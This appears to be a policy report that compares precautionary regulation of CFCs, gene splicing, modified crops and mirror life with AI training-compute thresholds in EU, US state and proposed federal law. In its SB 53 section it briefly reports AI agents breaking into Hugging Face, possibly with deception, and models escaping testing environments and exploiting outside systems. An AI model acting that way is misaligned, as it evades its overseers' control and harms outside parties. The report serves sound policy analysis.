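DuPont largely abandoned its research on CFC substitutes around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody had to buy them. It resumed the work in 1986, when regulation looked likely. This history contradicts the popular explanation that DuPont supported the treaty because it already had substitutes to sell. DuPont had reason to think substitutes were possible, which made it easier to accept limits, but the prospect of a rule also created the market for them.

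### Gene splicing: strict first, looser later

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dropped the plan after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or splice in DNA from animal viruses.

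No one had fallen ill from a spliced organism, and the letter's signers acknowledged that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end the pause. They disagreed about the danger, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought the pause should simply end. The group instead agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories for the most worrying experiments and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

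The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. They were a condition of funding, so they bound only work that NIH supported. Other federal agencies adopted them, and companies generally said they would follow them, but no federal law required companies to do so. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have regulated the research more widely, but passed none.

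The evidence soon favoured loosening the guidelines. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a germ that causes epidemics. NIH scientists then tested Berg's original worry directly. In a maximum-security laboratory, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria either failed to infect the mice or were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

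The rules were easy to relax because NIH could amend its own guidelines after taking expert advice and public comments. If Congress had passed one of the 1977 bills, lawmakers might have had to revisit the law each time the evidence changed.

Critics of precaution often cite this history. The blog post *Mirror Life* recounts the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus's argument that scientists and officials have repeatedly imagined disasters from new biology that never came, while the benefits did. For ordinary laboratory work, he seems to be right. Strict rules might explain the early absence of accidents, but laboratories have worked under much looser ones for over forty years. Still, the pause was short, didn't prevent the benefits, and gave scientists time to run tests that made the looser rules defensible.

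Asilomar's organisers got agreement partly by limiting the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons, changes to human genes and most questions about commercial use. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and rules on American research grants could not restrict it. The release of modified organisms outdoors also remained largely unresolved. In 1984 a federal judge stopped a field test of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost, because NIH had approved it without properly studying the test's effects on the environment.

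### Modified crops: one body of evidence, two sets of rules

The United States and the European Community wrote rules for modified crops before any were on sale. In 1986 the United States decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration added that it would treat food from a modified plant like other food unless something about the food itself, such as a new allergen, gave cause for concern. Companies consult the agency voluntarily before they sell a new variety. In 1990 the European Community instead required approval before the release of any organism altered by genetic engineering, whatever the change did.

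Scientists later came to agree that approved modified crops pose no greater health risk than conventional ones. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces this conclusion to decades of research. The World Health Organization and the US National Academies endorse it. The conclusion covers products that regulators have assessed, so it doesn't guarantee the safety of every future crop. It also has little bearing on effects on farms, where heavy use of weedkiller on tolerant crops has produced resistant weeds.

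The two sets of rules did not converge. Europe approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Denmark, declared that they would block approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing products through the food chain. No law imposed this moratorium, so lawyers call it "de facto". The timing matters because the first large shipments of modified soybeans from America arrived in 1996, soon after a food scandal. Earlier that year the British government had admitted, after years of reassurance, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef.

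The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in their favour in 2006. The panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in processing applications. Six member states had also banned crops that the EU had already approved, and the panel found that these bans lacked a proper risk assessment. Those governments could not use the treaty's exception for insufficient evidence, because the EU's own scientific committees had found enough evidence to assess the crops. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale, so the EU could keep its approval system and comply by processing applications faster.

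EU farmers have commercially grown almost no modified crops except one insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain, although the EU imports large amounts of modified soy for animal feed. In the United States, modified varieties cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize and soybeans. A 2015 EU law lets member states ban the cultivation of modified crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy or public order, and more than half of them have used it. This was more honest, because a government that opposed modified crops on social or economic grounds no longer had to present its objection as a finding about safety.

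Many Americans, like many Europeans, doubted the scientists' view that modified foods were safe, but the effect of that doubt depended on the law. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2014 whether modified foods were safe to eat, 88% of members of a large American scientific society said yes, compared with 37% of American adults. In Europe, each crop needed political approval, so opponents could stop it by persuading enough governments to withhold their votes. In the United States, most crops could go ahead unless an agency found a problem.

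### Europe's new law on edited plants

Newer techniques let breeders change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding foreign genes. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants edited this way fell under the 2001 law on modified organisms. That law exempts older methods in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, so a plant with many unknown changes could avoid the approval process required for a plant with a single known change. The European Commission points out that the 2001 law predates the new techniques.

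Regulation 2026/1388, which the European Parliament approved on 17 June 2026, divides edited plants into two categories. According to *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, category 1 covers plants equivalent to those found in nature or produced by conventional breeding. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the law on modified organisms. Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission has until then to adopt the detailed procedures, and it collected evidence for them in August and September.

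Experts disagreed about the criteria for category 1. The Commission's 2023 proposal limited the category to plants with no more than 20 changes of specified kinds. France's food safety agency objected that the criteria lacked a sound scientific basis, because the number of changes doesn't show what they do. The European Food Safety Authority replied that the number and types of change were within the range that conventional breeding produces. The two agencies were partly answering different questions, since a plant can be equivalent to a conventional one by this measure and still carry a new hazard, as conventional plants occasionally do.

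Lawmakers also spent much of their effort on questions that safety studies could not settle. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports bans on the plants in organic farming, limits on patents for traits that occur in nature, and safeguards for farmers who save seed. Even with scientific support for a change, Europe will have taken ten years after the court's ruling to put a replacement into effect.

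### Mirror life: a warning before the hazard exists

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might not recognise mirror bacteria. In the worst case, the bacteria could cause untreatable infections in people, animals and crops and spread unchecked through the environment.

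Nobody has made a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November, that one is perhaps ten to 30 years away. Governments nevertheless began to fund the work. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to projects that aimed to build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life, published a warning in *Science*, urging that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary.

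This request resembles the strong precautionary principle, but the usual objection to that principle, that a ban creates dangers of its own, is weak here. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that the main proposed use of mirror bacteria is to make mirror molecules for medicines, and that chemists could probably make enough of those molecules without the bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists raised the alarm and gave their owners a military advantage.

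Scientists and funders have acted since the warning, but governments have done little that is binding. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that several American funders have refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The UK's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse. At a 2025 summit for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life. The statement is weak evidence of a consensus because the summit required only 10% of attendees to endorse a statement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. In 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for international "red lines"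 well before the organisms become feasible. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a binding ban specifically on mirror life.

Some scientists dispute the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin said that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the centre's researchers consider the evidence on immunity less certain. They are offering grants for experiments that could settle such questions without building anything close to a mirror cell.

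Experts also disagree about which research to stop. Mirror molecules are useful and pose little danger, so nearly everyone wants to protect research on them. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble mirror proteins. It could make drug production easier, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker suggested that it might be a red line, while another thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce risk. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the warning, wants the limit set well short of a living organism, because if only the last step is off limits, one small breach is enough to cause the disaster.

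Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that a start-and-strengthen approach would fail for mirror life because it depends on warning signs, and there are few reliable ones before the first mirror organism exists. After that, the organism might be impossible to contain. They recommend that the United States commit never to develop mirror life and seek agreement with China and other scientific powers, even if it suspects others of pursuing it.

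### What besides consensus decided the outcomes

Consensus helped most where people could give something up with little loss. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales, and most CFC users could switch to something else. Biologists could continue nearly all their gene-splicing experiments if they used weakened bacteria. Mirror bacteria offer little that chemists can't already supply. The Kyoto Protocol had stronger science behind it than the Montreal Protocol did in 1987, but complying with it meant that countries had to cut their use of the fuels that ran their economies.

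Regulation is also easier when the people it must reach are few or depend on a single source of money. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could monitor production. NIH could influence thousands of American laboratories because it paid for their research, but it had no such influence over private companies or foreign governments. Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has few producers, but advanced models are the main business of several of them, so a cap would cost them far more than the Montreal Protocol cost DuPont.

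How strict a first rule should be depends partly on how easily the harm and the rule can be reversed. Ozone loss was gradual and measurable, and the layer could recover, so governments could begin with cuts that were too small and strengthen them later. With gene splicing, NIH could start with strict guidelines because it could easily loosen them. Starting with weak rules and strengthening them suits AI harms that grow in visible stages, such as cyberattacks, better than irreversible ones, such as the release of a dangerous model's parameters. As with modified crops, when people object to a technology for reasons other than safety, more evidence of safety won't persuade them, and a law that recognises only safety arguments encourages them to exaggerate the danger.

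| Case | State of the science at the time | Form of the rule | Means of revision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1987) | Agreement that growing CFC emissions would deplete ozone, but not on the size of the loss or the cause of the Antarctic hole | Binding treaty limits on production and consumption | Expert reviews at least every four years, and votes that can tighten existing limits without ratification | Phase-out of about 99% of the controlled substances, and a slow recovery of the ozone layer |
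| Gene splicing in the US (1976) | No demonstrated harm, and experts divided about the danger | Conditions on research funding | NIH could amend its guidelines after expert advice and public comment | Much looser rules within a few years, and no known epidemic from a spliced organism |
| Modified crops in the US (1986, 1992) | Little experience of the crops in commercial use | Existing product laws, with voluntary consultation on food safety | Agencies can change their policies within existing law | Very wide cultivation |
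| Modified crops in the EU (1990, 2001) | Little experience at first, then growing evidence that approved products were safe to eat | Binding approval for each modified organism | New legislation, with lighter rules for some edited plants from 2028 | Little cultivation, large imports for feed, and a defeat at the WTO |
| Mirror life (2024 onwards) | A hypothetical organism, with wide but not unanimous concern | Voluntary restraint and funders' refusals | No formal procedure, though the scientists who issued the warning invite contrary evidence | No known attempt under way to build one, and apparently no specific binding ban |

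## How AI laws use training compute, and stand-ins used for other technologies

The Montreal Protocol counts ozone-depleting chemicals by weight, multiplied by a score for how much ozone each one destroys. A tonne of one common halon counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11, a widely used CFC. Few regulators have a measure that tracks harm this closely. Most rely on a proxy and accept that it will cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones.

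Companies also respond to the proxy, since a firm slightly above a threshold has a reason to get below it. The rule works if the firm does this by making its product safer, but if it lowers only the measured value, the danger remains and the regulator can no longer see it.

### Size, tonnage and sequence length

Regulators pay special attention to very small particles because they can behave differently from larger particles of the same material. The surface area of a sphere divided by its volume is 6/*d*, where *d* is the diameter. A gram of 100-nanometre particles therefore has a hundred times the surface area of a gram of 10-micrometre particles, which can make it more reactive. Very small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones can't.

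In 2011 the European Commission recommended that EU laws all define a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Its scientific advisers had told it that 100 nanometres was a common convention but that no scientific evidence showed it was the right limit.

The definition depends on size, not toxicity, so it includes harmless particles of 80 nanometres and excludes harmful ones of 120. It is also based on the number of particles rather than their mass. A powder with 1,000 particles of 100 nanometres and 999 of 1,000 nanometres therefore qualifies, although the small ones make up only about 0.1% of its mass, because a particle ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass. The Commission planned to review the definition by the end of 2014 but revised it only in 2022. The revision kept both thresholds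 and mainly made the definition easier to apply, for instance by limiting it to solid particles. The US Food and Drug Administration took a more flexible approach in 2014. It also considers particles of up to 1,000 nanometres if a manufacturer has engineered them to have effects that depend on their size.

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, bases its requirements largely on tonnage. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it, and must supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people might be exposed to a chemical and how much testing its maker can afford. It does not measure toxicity, and because each company counts only its own tonnage, ten importers could each bring in 900 kilograms of a chemical without registering it. REACH partly corrects for this with rules based on hazard. Companies had to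 register known carcinogens in the first wave, by 2010, even at one tonne, and the list of chemicals that need special authorisation has no minimum tonnage.

REACH revised an earlier trigger. Under the previous rules, companies had to notify authorities of new chemicals in volumes of 10 kilograms a year or more, while the roughly 100,000 chemicals already on the market in 1981 were exempt. This discouraged companies from replacing old chemicals with safer new ones. REACH, which came into force in June 2007, put old and new chemicals on the same scale. The Commission promised another revision in 2020 but postponed its proposal more than once, and REACH's original bands still apply.

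Companies that make DNA to order often check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus or toxin gene. In voluntary guidance from 2010, the US government advised them to check each stretch of 200 base pairs, the paired units of DNA. Related organisms share many short sequences, so a longer match is more likely to identify a particular gene. But a customer could get around this check by ordering a 1,500-unit gene as about ten shorter pieces and joining them. As this became easier, the government revised its guidance in 2023 and asked companies to check stretches of 50 units by October 2026. In 2024 it issued a framework telling researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

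A shorter limit does not help detect a protein that works like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions.

The limits are all round numbers, and no regulator showed that harm begins at 100 nanometres, one tonne or 200 base pairs. These limits are easier to defend when a regulator also considers the hazard itself, as REACH does with carcinogens. American AI laws instead pair training compute with the developer's revenue, which helps identify companies that can afford to comply but does not measure how dangerous a model is.

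### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act treats training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP as evidence that a model is highly capable, not as the definition of a dangerous model. The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it identifies mainly by their "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes compute used for the main training run, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and generating artificial training data.

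A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. The Commission would consider factors such as the model's abilities and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it.

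Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026.

When negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission said the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It also said that the capabilities of models above the threshold were not yet understood well enough. This is a good reason to examine such models, but it isn't evidence that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP.

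The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act sets no formula for the new threshold, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed it.

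### How 10²⁶ spread

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers that crossed its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations to share their safety-test results and describe how they protected the model from theft. The order lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a rare case of a government adjusting a compute threshold for a particular hazard. It also covered data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed.

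The order gave no reason for these figures. No publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ at the time, so the main threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rules.

Days before the revocation, the Commerce Department published an export rule that applied the same compute threshold to the parameters of advanced closed models, which developers keep private. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best model whose parameters anyone could download, so the rule would have covered fewer models as open ones improved, without an amendment. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before companies had to comply.

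State legislators kept the 10²⁶ figure. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to Biden's order. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

The California Legislature's next attempt, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), became law that September. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Counting integer operations stops developers from avoiding the law by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

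SB 53 applies some duties to every developer of a frontier model and others only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, so a smaller company that trains a very large model has duties under SB 53 but faces no civil penalty for ignoring most of them.

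The Legislature did not explain why it chose 10²⁶. In its findings, it said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that models that are from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the Legislature drew on, had recommended combining compute with other measures. The Legislature did add a revenue test, which applies to the company rather than the model.

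New York's RAISE Act began with a different design. According to JD Supra, the version the governor first signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. It also covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. This clause addressed a gap, because distillation can reproduce much of a large model's ability with far less training.

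The governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers, who passed them in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the changes replaced the test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the final definition of a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Davis Polk, the count includes later fine-tuning, as in California.

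Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports that its sponsors built on the California and New York laws to create a national standard led by the states. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and a new requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. (Skadden still attributes a $100 million compute-cost test to New York, but that test comes from the version of the law before it was amended.) According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year after the rest of the law.

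| Rule | Training compute | Test of company size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption | None | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million revenue for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
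| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million revenue for the main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois law | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million revenue for the main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

South Korea has also used 10²⁶. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the figure to a government decree, which is easier to amend than a statute.

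A shared threshold simplifies compliance, since a developer can do one calculation for several states. But the states copied the 10²⁶ figure from one another and from a federal order that included no justification for it, so their agreement is not independent evidence that it is the right threshold.

Congress may still replace the state laws. A draft of the Great American AI Act largely follows their definitions but adds a revenue test for all frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Trump administration's 2026 executive order set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release and let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much compute brings a model within the scheme, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A Senate bill would require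 developers to give the agency access at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

### One model under two laws

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

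Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but would have no duties under SB 53 for this model. Meta reported using a similar amount of compute, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

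Further training could push the model over California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶.

A different design could put the example model below the European threshold. Many recent models are divided into parts called experts and use only some of them for each token, so the formula should count only the parameters in use. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. It would probably be less capable than a model that used all of them, but the saving in compute would be larger than the loss in ability.

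*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to verify a developer's training compute figure. Regulators also cannot tell whether a developer has stayed below a threshold through distillation or by splitting a training run between several places. Splitting a run resembles ordering a gene in short pieces to avoid screening.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

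SB 53 requires disclosure mainly so that later laws can rest on better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement the law, describes this as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

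After nearly a year, the public can see only part of what the law has produced. Large developers must publish their risk frameworks, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but they may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. The Legislature observed that leading developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so this requirement mainly adds consistency and the threat of a penalty for breaking a published commitment. Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents by 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported or whether the state has learned anything new.

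The definition of an incident may also be too narrow. A loss of control or the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm generally counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single event. Nobody has reported injuries from the 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face. OpenAI would clearly have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that happened.

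On 18 November 2026 California announced recommendations to strengthen its AI safety framework. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. It is unclear how many of these came to light through SB 53.

Most of the recommendations would need new legislation. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare ways to shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

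None of the announcement's main recommendations changes the 10²⁶ threshold. But the state wants the baseline standards to apply to all AI companies, which would make the threshold matter less. This would also partly reverse the Legislature's 2025 decision to spare smaller companies by limiting SB 53 to the largest models.

### Anthropic's lower line

In its June 2026 framework for federal law, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a lower threshold (Anthropic, 2026). The law would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded company with little revenue, which SB 53's main duties would miss.

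The table applies the EU, California and Anthropic tests to some invented companies.

| Largest model | AI revenue (the company's only revenue) | AI research spending | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 million | $100 million | Presumed covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $2 billion | $800 million | Presumed covered | Not covered | Covered |
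| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | $300 million | Presumed covered | Some duties | Not covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | $2 billion | Presumed covered | Some duties | Covered |

Anthropic says the thresholds reflect its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. This reason is more relevant than the one American legislators gave for the 10²⁶ threshold, but the framework does not include the data needed to check it.

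In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Some critics thought the bill would regulate too many companies, and others thought it would regulate them too weakly.

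David Sacks, a former adviser on AI to President Trump, argued that the bill's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covered too much. In a post on X, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Leading models now use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued on 30 November that the rule would give large laboratories an advantage because they could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller firms and independent developers.

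Sacks is right that 10²⁵ no longer marks the frontier. But under the June framework, a small company that crossed it would have no duties unless it also had $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and few small companies do. If the bill keeps both the compute and financial conditions, his objection is stronger as a warning about the future, since more companies will meet the financial condition as the industry grows. His objection applies better to the EU's law, which has the same compute threshold but no test of company size.

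Safety advocates objected to the bill's limits on what the government could do about the models it covered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court before it could block a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, and the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

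Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that evaluators who need no licence would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. He also argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

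Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the provisions on state law, and that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He said the draft took its figures for deaths and damage from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz thinks those figures are too high, and that the Hugging Face incident has made this easier to show. His argument is persuasive for incident reports, because near misses can warn regulators about larger accidents, but it is less clear that it holds for the power to block a model, where a mistake would harm the developer much more.

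### Following the frontier or the danger

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise the Legislature, which would have to amend the law to change the compute threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). The final law gives officials less discretion, but it also makes an outdated threshold more likely to stay in force.

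The law requires the department to recommend a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of AI development. The department must prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. If training compute at the frontier keeps doubling every six months, it will grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold meant to track it would have to be raised often. Crowell & Moring cite a forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026.

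Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on a few wealthy companies, as Sacks would prefer. But a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one, and a higher threshold would exempt its developer without anyone having shown that the model is harmless. According to Anthropic's framework, the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If it does, a threshold meant to track danger should fall too, even though one meant to track the frontier should rise.

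Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities rather than training compute. Such a threshold would measure something closer to the danger, as the Montreal Protocol's scores do for chemicals. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so duties that start before training would still need a trigger that developers can calculate in advance.

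## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

Developers can calculate training compute in advance, but that doesn't show that it identifies the models that need a closer look. Like a medical screening test, a compute threshold can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one.

### The two error rates

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 20 of them could give serious help to someone planning an attack. The table shows how two thresholds might sort these hypothetical models.

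| | Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models above it | 16 | 8 |
| Dangerous models below it | 4 | 12 |
| Harmless models above it | 36 | 6 |
| Harmless models below it | 144 | 174 |
| False negative rate | 20% (4 of 20) | 60% (12 of 20) |
| False positive rate | 20% (36 of 180) | 3% (6 of 180) |

The higher threshold covers 30 fewer harmless models but misses eight more dangerous ones. If the rule only requires developers to report a training run, catching those eight justifies the 36 unnecessary reports that the lower threshold would produce. Wrongly blocking 36 models would be a serious drawback if the rule forbade release. Six of the 14 models above the higher threshold are also harmless, so crossing it would not prove that a model is dangerous.

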